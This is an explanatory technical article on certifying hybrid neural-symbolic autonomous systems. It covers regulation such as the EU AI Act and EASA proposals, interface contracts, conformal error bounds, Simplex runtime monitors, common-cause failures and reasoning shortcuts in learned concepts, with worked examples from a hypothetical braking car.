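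For the second group, the effect depends on the industry. The high-risk duties apply directly to medical devices. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act instead requires the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes each sector's rules. Article 106 does this for rail and Article 108 for aviation. Article 108 is the reason for EASA's rulemaking, and EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the Act's requirements mostly through aviation rules, while a manufacturer of diagnostic software must comply with both the Act and medical-device law.

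The original 2024 text of the EU AI Act applied the high-risk duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Project plans should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, since many older guides still give the original timetable.

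The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. It doesn't require a particular architecture, such as one with readable rules. People affected by certain decisions also have a right to a clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most Annex III uses, but not critical infrastructure or products that are high-risk only through Annex I. A patient whose scan goes through a hybrid device therefore doesn't have this right merely because the device is high-risk.

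The Act's mechanism for handling changes resembles the FDA's. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider planned, documented and submitted to the first assessment do not count as substantial. A manufacturer selling in both markets could base its American and European documents on the same list of planned changes and the same tests, although approval in one doesn't carry over to the other.

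### The demands side by side

The entries for EASA refer to proposals, and those for the AI Act to its high-risk duties.

| Regime | Traceability | Explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | Requirements to code and tests, in both directions | No separate demand; the design documents serve | Analyse the impact and repeat the affected verification |
| ISO 26262 (cars) and IEC 61508 (general) | Requirements to design, code and tests | No separate demand | Analyse the impact before modifying |
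| EASA's NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 | Evidence about data and, in Issue 03, knowledge; a declared operational domain as a substitute for full tracing | One form for users in operation, another for engineers, certifiers and investigators | Control versions, manage changes and monitor performance in service |
| ISO 21448 (cars) | Triggering conditions to hazards, design measures and tests | No demand for individual decisions | Reassess when use on the road reveals new hazards |
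| ISO/PAS 8800 (cars) | Vehicle requirements to AI requirements and datasets | No fixed form; can support the safety argument | Monitor in use and re-examine the AI and its data |
| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Safety claims to evidence | No fixed form; the argument must be open to independent assessment | Update the safety case when a change affects it |
| FDA change plans (medical devices) | Each planned change to a test method and acceptance limits | Information for users about the device and its updates | Make authorised changes without a new submission; others may need one |
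| EU AI Act | Technical documentation of design, data and testing | Output that users can interpret; a right to an account of the decision for most Annex III uses | New assessment after a substantial modification, with an exception for planned changes to systems that keep learning |

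## Dividing the system so that it can be checked

Current standards leave applicants to work out most of the requirements at the boundary between a network and its rules. Where engineers draw that boundary and what they pass across it largely determine how much of the system anyone can verify. A single network that turned camera images directly into brake commands would have no intermediate facts to check. The one-rule car has two, `pedestrian` and `red_light`, so a tester can compare them with what is in the street and a verifier can examine the rule on its own.

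Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues extend this idea to whole systems in a plan called the Foundation Model Assurance Stack. Foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models, describe scenes and propose rules but never control the vehicle directly. Testers look for failures and measure where behaviour starts to become unsafe. Verifiers prove properties of the parts that are simple enough for proof, and derive limits from those properties. A runtime layer then applies the rules, measurements and limits during operation.

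The stack is a research agenda, and the paper reports no complete system built to it. It does make clear that designers first have to decide which facts to expose at the interfaces, because no later test, proof or monitor can refer to a fact that isn't exposed.

### Writing the contract

An interface contract specifies what a component assumes and what it guarantees. If each component's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions, verifiers can examine the components separately and combine the results.

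Besides uncertainty and a way to report "unknown", Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues want contracts to define the vocabulary, coordinates, units, period of validity and origin of each piece of information. A contract for the car's perception network might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Clause | Content | Can software check it on the road? |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Daylight, a clean lens, at most 50 km/h, ten images a second | Mostly, with a light sensor, the speedometer and image checks |
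| Vocabulary | `pedestrian`: a person on foot or in a wheelchair, with any part of the body on the carriageway, up to 40 m ahead. `red_light`: the signal for the car's own lane shows red | No, not without a second source of information |
| Units | Distance in metres from the front bumper, along the lane | Only for impossible values, such as a negative distance |
| Time | Each report carries the time of its image and expires 0.2 seconds later | Yes |
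| Uncertainty | The reported distance to a pedestrian is within 1.4 m of the true one with a probability of at least 99% | No, because the true distance is not available |
| Unknown | The network reports `unknown` for scores from 0.05 up to 0.5, and whenever glare or dirt hides part of the road | Yes for scores, partly for glare |
| Duty of the rules | Treat expired reports as `unknown`, and never turn `unknown` into false | Yes, and verifiers can prove it beforehand |

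As the last column shows, software can easily check the form and age of a report while the car is moving, but not whether the report is true.

At the junction at dusk, this contract would have turned both of the network's scores into `unknown`. Dusk also violates the daylight assumption, so the guarantees no longer apply and the rules must not rely on any of the reports.

If concepts can also be `unknown`, the rule must handle three values. The car stops if either concept is true, even if the other is unknown, and goes if both are false. In every other case the result is unknown, and the car might slow to a speed at which it can stop within the road it has confirmed to be clear.

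Slowing the car after every `unknown` result would cause false alarms. If an empty road produces `unknown` in one image out of 100, a car that takes ten images a second will slow down every ten seconds on average. The engineers could require three unknown images in a row before the car slows, which would remove most false alarms but delay the response by 0.2 seconds, or nearly three metres at 50 km/h.

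The figures in neighbouring contracts also have to be compatible. *NeuroStrata*'s sample specifications allow an error of 0.1 metres in combined sensor data and require the planner to avoid obstacles within a radius of 2 metres. A planner that stays exactly 2 metres from an obstacle's reported position may be only 1.9 metres from the obstacle itself. The system would then miss the intended clearance even though each component had met its own specification.

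### Where the 1.4 metres comes from

A figure in a contract needs supporting evidence. One way to provide it is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one.

The engineers collect 999 images of pedestrians that they did not use in training, and measure the true distance in each. They run the network on these calibration images, calculate the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest. For *N* examples and an allowed failure rate α, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, give the position of the bound in the sorted list as

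⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈1,000 × 0.99⌉ = 990,

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 990th smallest error is 1.4 metres, that is the figure for the contract.

The reasoning assumes that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. A new image brings the total to 1,000, and its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the sorted list, so it has a 99% probability of falling within the first 990. The argument requires no knowledge of the network's weights and no assumption about how the errors are distributed, which makes it attractive for a component that nobody can interpret.

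A missed pedestrian has no reported distance, so engineers who calibrate only on detected pedestrians learn nothing about misses. They can instead count each miss as an infinite error. The bound then becomes infinite if there are ten or more misses among the 999 images.

The 99% is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of images contain low sun, all the failures could occur in those images, and the network would then exceed the bound in a fifth of them. Perception errors can also depend on the system's state, since a camera image may blur at high speed. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a separate bound for each. They tested the method on a standard benchmark in which a car with a camera climbs a hill, and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. In both cases, the range of positions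 and speeds the car might reach was much smaller than with bounds that varied only over time. An earlier version, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), describes such bounds as an "interface" between neural perception and symbolic verification. A verifier can use the bound in a proof about the rest of the system without modelling the camera.

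A conformal prediction bound with a 1% failure rate needs at least 99 examples, and one with a failure rate of one in a million needs at least 999,999. Conformal prediction therefore works well for setting a safety margin but is poorly suited to showing that a failure almost never happens.

### From one image to a whole manoeuvre

A car that brakes for a pedestrian uses many images, and the bound should hold for all of them. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If the error on each of ten images has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, there is at least a 90% chance that all ten errors stay within it, even if they are closely related.

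The union bound requires more calibration data as the number of images grows. For the error bounds to hold on all of ten images with 99% probability, each may fail only 0.1% of the time, so the engineers must use the largest of their 999 calibration errors as the bound. For 100 images, or ten seconds of driving, they need at least 9,999 examples. Geng and colleagues warn that such bounds become too cautious to be practical over long periods.

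The union bound works for related images, but the calibration does not. Suppose all 999 calibration images come from one video. At ten images a second, it lasts 100 seconds and may show a dozen people. Each image looks almost the same as the ones before and after it, so a shuffled version would be easy to tell from the original, and the images are therefore not exchangeable. If all those people wore dark coats on a pale, sunlit road, the errors may all be small. The network's errors could then exceed the bound far more than 1% of the time at the next junction, and the calculation would not reveal this.

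Taking a single image from each of 999 separate drives is better. Engineers can also treat each drive as one example. They select one ten-image approach to a pedestrian from each drive, record its largest error and sort the 999 results. With 99% probability, the errors on all ten images of a new approach are then no larger than the 990th smallest result, so the union bound is no longer necessary. This holds however similar the images within a drive are, as long as the drives are exchangeable.

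Even a correct bound can stop being true if the car moves to a new city or gets a different camera, or if the developers retrain the network. A change to the planner can also make the bound wrong, because a car that approaches junctions faster takes different pictures of them. A contract should therefore record the software versions and driving conditions behind each bound.

### Simplex and shields

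Runtime monitors and fallback controllers are parts of the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha introduced for control systems. A capable but unverified controller normally operates the system, and a switch hands control to the fallback if the monitor finds it unsafe to continue. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues describe this as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller may propose any action but can act only while the safety conditions hold.

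The system must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still prevent an accident. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by requiring the system to start in a set of states where the fallback always has a safe action that keeps the system in that set.

For the car, these are the combinations of speed and distance at which it can still stop in time. If it travels at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *L* and brakes with deceleration *a*, it needs a distance of

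*vL* + *v*² / 2*a*.

At 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second), with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 15.6 metres (2.8 during the delay and 12.9 during braking, before rounding the total). The contract allows the reported distance to be 1.4 metres too long, so the monitor must order braking when the reported distance is 17.0 metres. The contract's 99% also applies to this result. Even with perfect logic, a monitor with a threshold of 16 metres would order braking too late in the worst case that the contract permits.

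A shield, by contrast, leaves the advanced controller in charge. If the planner proposes to accelerate towards a junction, the shield might substitute a constant speed. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using shields for local violations and switching to the fallback when the assumptions behind the learned controller fail.

Shields also have to check far enough ahead. A shield that checks only the next tenth of a second would let a car 3 metres from a wall continue at 50 kilometres an hour, because the car would travel only 1.4 metres in that time, even though no action could then prevent the collision.

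The *Synergistic Simplex* design adds a step before the fallback. When the safety layer rejects an action, it sends the violated limits back to the learned planner, which proposes another. The safety layer checks the second proposal too, and uses the fallback only if that also fails. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues prove that the final action is always safe under three assumptions: the check never approves an unsafe action, the fallback always has a safe one, and the safety layer is operating in the conditions its designers specified. The proof is short, and most of the engineering work is in making those assumptions true.

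### A drone that checks the next second

*Real-Time Reachability for Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Autonomous Navigation* (Potteiger, Manzanas-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) presents RusTReach, a predictive monitor for a drone with a hybrid neural-symbolic control system. A symbolic planner finds a route and divides it into waypoints. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, flies the drone towards whatever nearby target it receives.

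RusTReach chooses that target every tenth of a second. It considers five points along the route, starting with the one nearest the next waypoint. For each, it calculates a chain of boxes that approximates where the drone could be over the next second if the network steered it towards that point. It picks the first point whose boxes touch no obstacle. If time remains, it repeats the calculation in smaller steps to make the boxes tighter.

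The researchers ran the software on a small embedded computer, an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, while the drone flew 1,000 routes through a simulated neighbourhood. The obstacles stood still in one experiment, and some crossed the route at half a metre per second in the other. A flight counted as a failure if the drone collided with something, ran out of time or found no safe target.

| Method | Failures, fixed obstacles | Failures, moving obstacles | Mean flight time, fixed obstacles |
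|---|---|---|---|
| Network flies straight to each waypoint | 33.8% | 57.0% | 13.5 s |
| Earlier method with a learned safety function | 0.4% | 16.3% | 30.5 s |
| RusTReach, assuming constant control | 0.1% | 14.9% | 18.0 s |
| RusTReach, using the network's own responses | 0.0% | 6.6% | 18.0 s |

The full version took 8 to 11 milliseconds on average to choose a target and missed none of its 100-millisecond deadlines. Checking a learned controller's future position is therefore feasible on modest hardware.

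The results do not guarantee safety. To save time, RusTReach calculates the network's response only at the centre of each box, although the response may differ elsewhere in it. There is also no fallback controller, so the drone needs outside help if all five targets fail the check. Most importantly for a hybrid system, the software was given the positions and movements of the obstacles, so the experiment did not test whether the drone could detect them.

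### Does a monitor make the network's workings irrelevant?

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue that the correctness of the learned model need not be a prerequisite for "every system-level safety claim". Supporters of runtime monitoring sometimes go further and suggest that monitoring removes the need to show that the model is correct. The more careful claim is right in some cases. If a speed limiter reads the wheel sensors and can cut the engine's power, nobody needs to understand the network to show that the car will stay below 50 kilometres an hour on a level road.

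The drone experiment gives one reason for doubt. One version of RusTReach assumed that the control signal would stay constant for the next second, while the other calculated how the network would respond as the drone moved. With moving obstacles, the version that ignored the network's responses failed more than twice as often.

A more serious problem arises when the monitor and the planner use the same concepts. Suppose the car's monitor orders braking whenever `pedestrian` is true and the distance is below 17 metres. At dusk, the network misses a person ahead and reports `pedestrian` as false. The planner drives on, and the monitor does not order braking. The car would hit the person even if both programs had been proved correct.

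*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examined safety controllers of this kind in a driving system. They received the car's own state and the estimated positions and relative speeds of obstacles, but no raw LiDAR data. Such a controller can brake when the planner drives too close to a listed obstacle, but it cannot detect that an obstacle is missing from the list.

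Using the network's own confidence score as the monitor doesn't help much either. Grosvenor and colleagues point out that the score "shares every blind spot of the model it is judging". They also cite experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy. The established defence is design diversity, which means building the backup differently.

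Engineers call failures with a shared origin common-cause failures, and even a small proportion of them changes the arithmetic. Suppose a planner and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the component has to work. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a fraction β of each component's failures has a cause that disables both, and *p* is the failure rate of each, the joint rate is

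β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 |
| All | 1,000 |

If the two parts share a tenth of their failures, they fail together about once in 10,000 demands, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In the last row, the monitor adds no protection, which is the case for the car at dusk, at least for missed pedestrians.

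Developers can estimate the shared fraction by running the monitor on scenes in which the network is known to fail. An independent monitor would fail in about one of these scenes in 1,000, whereas one that shares a tenth of the network's failures would fail in about one in ten. A safety case that multiplies two failure rates should include the result of this test.

### A second source of facts, and what it costs

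The best answer to this objection is to give the monitor its own information about the world. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this for obstacle detection. It cites investigators' published reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In all four, the system failed to detect something in its path or ignored it. In one, it disregarded a pedestrian because it kept changing its classification of her.

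Their safety layer avoids this by detecting obstacles without classifying them. To prevent a collision, it only has to detect that something is in the way and measure how far away it is. The layer applies a geometric algorithm called Depth Clustering directly to LiDAR data. The laser beams are stacked vertically, and on a flat road each beam meets the ground further away than the one below it. Where the line between neighbouring points rises steeply, the algorithm marks an obstacle. Because the method is purely geometric, the researchers could derive the minimum height at which it is certain to detect an obstacle at a given distance.

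That limit determines how fast the car may drive. For obstacles at least 0.75 metres tall, the researchers calculated a maximum safe speed of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres an hour, assuming a delay of 10 milliseconds and the same deceleration as in the junction example. However, the worst-case delays they measured were 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 for the steps that follow. With a total delay of 48 milliseconds, the same formula gives 17.4 metres per second. The difference is small, but an assessor should expect the two figures to agree.

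Bansal, Kim and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected in several pieces. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the obstacles. This is a strong result, but the count includes the same objects in successive frames, so far fewer than 7,565 cases are independent.

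The researchers also ran 2,400 simulations in which a stationary vehicle blocked the road and Baidu's Apollo was the main driving system. In a third of the runs, they deleted obstacles from Apollo's output to imitate a network failure. Below the safe speed, the results were the same as for a car that braked from the first moment, but there were more collisions above it. The experiment shows that the backup works when only the network fails. It can't reveal common causes of failure, because the researchers created the failures in software while the LiDAR had a clear view.

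Weather is a common cause of failure if the main system also relies on LiDAR. The researchers estimate that haze reduces the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres in clear air. Haze would reduce this to 10 metres and lower the safe speed to about 44 kilometres an hour. Dense fog would reduce it to 1 metre, and the method could not work because the nearest point at which a beam reaches the ground is 3.9 metres away.

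The guarantee is also narrow, covering only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The mathematical analysis covers the separation of obstacles from the ground but not the later steps that filter out false detections. The safety layer intervenes only if the main system has missed an obstacle. If a deer jumps into the road and the main system detects it, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. The researchers chose this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two. The design therefore does not correct a planner that detects a pedestrian but makes a bad decision.

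Finally, the safety layer can make the ride slower and less comfortable because it can respond only by braking. In simulation, the car braked more with the layer than without it. *Synergistic Simplex* proposes reducing this effect by letting the layer use some of the network's outputs, in particular the position of the lane, although safety standards normally forbid such use. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues consider lane detection independent of obstacle detection if neither uses the other's output, directly or through other components. But both may use the same camera and could then fail together in low sun, so a developer who adopts the design needs to examine shared physical causes of failure as well as the flow of data.

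For the one-rule car, LiDAR could back up only half of the rule, because it can detect a person in the road but not the colour of a traffic light. A radio message from the traffic light would be a separate source for `red_light`, if every junction had a transmitter. A second camera with a different network would be easier to install, but low sun could blind both cameras. Without a separate source, the car's safety at a red light still depends on the network, and its developers have to find out what makes it report `red_light`.

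## Checking that the system's symbols mean what their names say

A network may output `red_light` at every red light and still have learned the wrong meaning, because it may also output `red_light` for pedestrians. Labelling every light and person in every image is expensive, so developers of research systems of this kind usually label each image only with the correct action, "stop" or "go", and adjust the network until the rules produce that action. This creates the risk because the training never checks whether `red_light` corresponds to a traffic light. Developers can avoid much of the problem by first training a detector on labelled lights and pedestrians and adding the rules afterwards, but they have to pay for the labels.

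### One rule and 27 maps

The concept extractor is the network that turns an image into concepts, and the inference layer is the set of rules that turns concepts into an action. Let *g* stand for the true facts of a scene, such as "pedestrian, no red light", and β for the inference layer. Training gives the network a map α, which takes the true facts *g* to the concepts the network reports, α(*g*). If the network has grounded its concepts correctly, α(*g*) = *g* for every scene. Labels for actions enforce only a weaker condition:

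β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every *g* in the training data.

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as a map that satisfies this condition but differs from the correct one. The car example has four combinations of facts, and the table compares the correct map with two shortcuts that produce the same actions.

| True facts | Correct report | Swapped | Merged | Action in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
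| Neither | neither | neither | neither | go |
| Red light only | `red_light` | `pedestrian` | `red_light` | stop |
| Pedestrian only | `pedestrian` | `red_light` | `red_light` | stop |
| Both | both | both | `red_light` | stop |

A scene with neither must be reported as "neither", because that is the only report that lets the car go. Each of the other three combinations can be reported as any of the three that stop the car. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps that fit the labels perfectly, and only one of them is right. The data already contain all four combinations, so another million images would not rule out any of the other 26.

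The number of maps that fit grows quickly, because each group of *M* combinations that lead to the same action multiplies it by *M* to the power *M*. Suppose the engineers add `green_light` and let the car go only if the light is green and neither of the other concepts is true. One of the eight combinations now means "go" and seven mean "stop", so 7 to the power 7, or 823,543, maps fit.

With the original two concepts, the count falls to one if the network extracts each concept separately, so that `pedestrian` can depend only on whether there is a pedestrian, and `red_light` only on whether the light is red. Each concept then has four possible maps: correct, inverted, always true and always false. The scene with neither a pedestrian nor a red light rules out "inverted" and "always true" for both concepts. The car must stop for a pedestrian even without a red light, which rules out "always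 false" for `pedestrian`. It must also stop for a red light on an empty road, which rules out "always false" for `red_light` and leaves only the correct map for each concept.

This argument requires training images that show pedestrians in the road while the cars have a green light. Pedestrians mostly cross while the cars have a red light. If the training data show only those crossings, the red light explains every stop, and a network that never reports pedestrians fits the data as well as the correct one.

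### What unlimited data cannot fix

Marconato and colleagues set out two impossibility results for networks flexible enough to learn any map. If two combinations of concepts lead to the same action, some incorrect extractors will also fit the labels, however large the dataset. A 2024 theorem by Yang and others adds that an extractor can then make no mistakes on the actions while its concept error, on a scale that penalises confident mistakes heavily, is arbitrarily large. Even perfect accuracy on the final decision therefore can't support a claim about the concepts by itself.

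Wang and others showed in 2023 that labels for the final answer can be enough for a network to learn the intended meanings of its symbols if the same network reads each part of the input separately, and if the rule gives a different answer for each value when all the parts are equal. Adding two digits meets the second condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all have different sums. The condition fails when the rule gives only whether two bits differ, because two zeros give the same answer as two ones, and the network can learn to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

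Even in the favourable case, the guarantee is loose. For two digits, the bound on the concept error shrinks with the square root of the error on the sum, so the error on the sum must fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold.

### Label accuracy beside concept accuracy

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* measured how often networks learn a shortcut, which a developer can't tell from the number of possible shortcuts. It tested three designs: DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss (which penalises a network for outputs that break the rules), and Logic Tensor Networks (which treat truth as a matter of degree).

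In the first experiment, the data contained every combination of concepts. One task was to decide whether the number of ones among three bits was odd, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. The researchers trained each design until they had 30 models that fitted the labels almost perfectly, then examined the concepts those models had learned. On the bit task, every model had learned a shortcut. On the digit task, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog models, 82.9% of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks had learned one. When they made the networks process each bit or digit separately, none of the models learned a shortcut.

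Later experiments still processed each digit separately but left some combinations of digits out of the training data. EvenOdd trains on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can swap the even and odd digits and still get every training sum right. AddMul has only three pairs, and the network must compute their sum, their product or both. The full version of BDD-OIA, the driving dataset used for the one-rule car example, has real driving images with four possible actions and 21 yes-or-no concepts. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100.

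| Task | System | F1 for the final answer | F1 for the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| EvenOdd | Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| AddMul, sum only | Semantic Loss | 99.5 | 0.0 |
| AddMul, product only | Semantic Loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| AddMul, both | Semantic Loss | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
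| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

On EvenOdd, the Semantic Loss system got almost every sum right while misidentifying almost every digit. The driving result is less clear-cut. Adding concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points, from 39.4, and lowered the action score by about three points. A network trained on concept labels alone reached a concept score of 60.3, so about 60 seems to be the highest score this network can reach with these labels. Missing concept labels therefore explain about a third of the gap between 39.4 and a perfect score. The rest must have other causes, including poor annotation. In many left-turn scenes, the annotators had marked the relevant concepts as absent.

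*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) brings these tasks together in rsbench, a common test suite of arithmetic, logic and driving problems. For every task except BDD-OIA, a generator can produce new data, including scenes unlike the training data, where shortcuts are most harmful. In BDD-OIA and its synthetic counterpart, SDD-OIA, the rules remain ambiguous even if the training data contain every combination of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that obtaining good concepts is a "far-from-solved problem" for both purely neural and hybrid models.

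*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) used three rsbench tasks. Without any remedy, DeepProbLog's concept scores were 4 on EvenOdd, 25 on Kand-Logic (a puzzle about coloured shapes) and 8 on BDD-OIA (the driving task). The set-up differed from the earlier study's, so the BDD-OIA score is not evidence of a decline from 39.4.

### A correct stop for a false reason

With the merged network from the first table, the car stops when a pedestrian steps into the road, but the log records a red light as the reason. The action is correct, the rule engine has followed its rule, and the system does well on every accuracy test of stopping and going. Only someone who compares the log with the street will notice the error. A proof that the car always brakes for `pedestrian` would also give little assurance, because this network never outputs that symbol.

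Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm if users only need accurate predictions that obey the rules. This is a weak defence of shortcuts in a safety-critical system, because users lose the readable reasons and the predictions may become unreliable if the rules or driving conditions change.

The main example is an ambulance. Engineers take the car's trained network and add a rule that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When a person steps out, the merged network reports only `red_light`, and the ambulance drives on. The new rule is sensible and the network is unchanged, but adding the rule makes a previously harmless error lethal.

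Change control should therefore require new tests of every concept used by a new or altered rule, even if the network is identical to the approved version. Retraining can also introduce errors. If the engineers add `stop_sign`, which also leads to "stop", and retrain the network, it may learn to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing.

### Counting shortcuts before training

A developer can look for ambiguity before training, because the ambiguity depends on the rules, the list of concepts and the combinations in the data. The rsbench suite includes a program for this, countrss, which represents each possible map as a grid of zeros and ones, writes the conditions on the map as a logical formula, and estimates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the formula manageable, the program assumes that the network extracts concepts separately. A network that processes the whole image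 at once may have more shortcuts than the program counts, so the developer has to check that the assumption fits the network's design.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a simpler check for whether any wrong map fits the rules, using a program that searches for a second solution besides the intended one. In one example, a network has to assign the digits 0 to 3 to four kinds of image. The rules require only that the first and fourth digits add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments use each digit once and satisfy both rules. Only one is intended, so the other seven are shortcuts. If someone confirms that the first digit is 0 and the second is 1, only the intended assignment remains.

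A quicker check is whether every swap of two concepts breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that rules must pass this check to be free of shortcuts, but that passing isn't enough. Their counterexample has the structure of a three-phase traffic light whose rules specify only the order of the phases. Swapping any two names breaks the order, but a network can label red as "green", green as "amber" and amber as "red" without breaking it.

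They also show that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every large rule set. With a limit of 10,000 solutions, however, their program took about half a second or less on each of eight rsbench tasks. It found between 1 and 35 shortcuts in the four tasks with digits or bits, and reached the limit in both driving tasks. The driving counts come from a handful of synthetic examples, and a full training set could lower these counts but not raise them.

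Requiring the network to use each concept name exactly once removed every shortcut in two of the digit tasks. Much of the theory assumes that the network meets this requirement, and therefore doesn't cover merging, where the network gives two concepts the same name. Merging is one of the errors a driving system most needs to avoid.

The repair procedure fixes the meaning of one concept at a time until only one map remains. One or two fixes were enough for the digit and bit tasks. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for each of its concepts, and no strategy succeeded on SDD-OIA. The driving rules did very little to constrain what the concepts mean, at least with so few examples.

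A count of zero shortcuts is useful evidence. For systems that combine concepts by probability, it also rules out networks that spread probability across several wrong maps, provided the network fits the labels perfectly and the assumptions behind the count hold. A count above zero shows only that a shortcut is possible, so testers still need to measure whether the trained network has learned one.

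### Measuring the concepts

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. Suppose testers label 1,000 images from ordinary driving, of which 900 show neither a pedestrian nor a red light, 80 show only a red light, 15 show both and 5 show only a pedestrian. The merged network is right about `pedestrian` in 980 images, or 98%, even though it misses all 20 images with pedestrians. It is right about `red_light` in 995.

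Only the five images with a pedestrian and no red light reveal the false reports of `red_light`, so testers should collect a fixed number of images for each combination rather than sample ordinary traffic. If the network makes no mistakes on 299 independent images of one combination, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on that combination is below 1%. Testing the car's four combinations this way would take 1,196 labelled images. With thirty concepts, testers cannot cover every combination, so they have to concentrate on concepts that lead to the same action, which training on actions cannot separate.

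A confusion matrix, which compares the true combinations with the reported ones, shows errors that an average score does not. When the AddMul systems learned only products, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks scored 76 and 78 on concepts, but each failed to recognise one of the digits every time it appeared.

The rsbench suite also measures concept collapse, defined as 1 − *p*/*m*, where *m* is the number of possible combinations and *p* is the number that the network outputs. The merged network outputs two of the four, so its collapse is 0.5. The swapped network outputs all four and scores 0, the same as a correct network, so a low collapse score can't replace checking against labelled images.

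Developers without concept labels can train several networks from different starting points and compare the concepts they learn. If the networks all produce the right actions but assign different concepts to the same inputs, at least some of them have learned shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that the concepts are correct, because the networks may all have learned the same shortcut.

Developers can rename the concepts after training to match what the network has learned. Exchanging the two names corrects the swapped network, but no renaming can correct the merged network, because it gives the same output for a pedestrian and a red light.

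### Scores that carry more than their name

Tests that treat concepts as either true or false can miss leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something else. Suppose the car's software combines scores with the probability formula from the example of the junction at dusk, and annotators marked "stop" whenever a cyclist was in the way, although no rule mentions cyclists. The network can learn to respond to a cyclist by scoring both `pedestrian` and `red_light` at 0.3. Each score is below the threshold, but together they give 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, so the car stops and the decision path doesn't show that a cyclist was the reason.

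Testers can look for leakage by rounding each score to true or false before the rules use it, then comparing the decisions with the originals. If many decisions change, the scores may be leaking information, although rounding also discards legitimate doubt, such as doubt about a half-hidden pedestrian. Rounding the scores permanently would stop the leakage, but this car would then drive at the cyclist. It is better to add the missing concept and a rule for it.

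Concept bottleneck models predict named concepts and usually pass them to a learned final layer instead of written rules. Leakage is a known weakness of these models, and according to *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), they remain prone to it when concept labels are scarce.

When a system also learns the rules in its final layer, wrong concepts and wrong rules can cancel each other out and produce correct outputs. Marconato and colleagues report that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber ordinary ones, and that a network with accurate concepts may still learn the wrong rules. Anyone testing such a system has to check both the concepts and the rules.

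### Choosing a remedy

Concept labels are the most dependable remedy, and Bortolotti and colleagues call them the only general one. They are also expensive, and partial labelling can leave dangerous gaps. If the car's developers label only `red_light`, the number of possible maps falls from 27 to four. Three of those four are still wrong, and their errors all concern whether a pedestrian is present while the light is red, which is information the ambulance needs.

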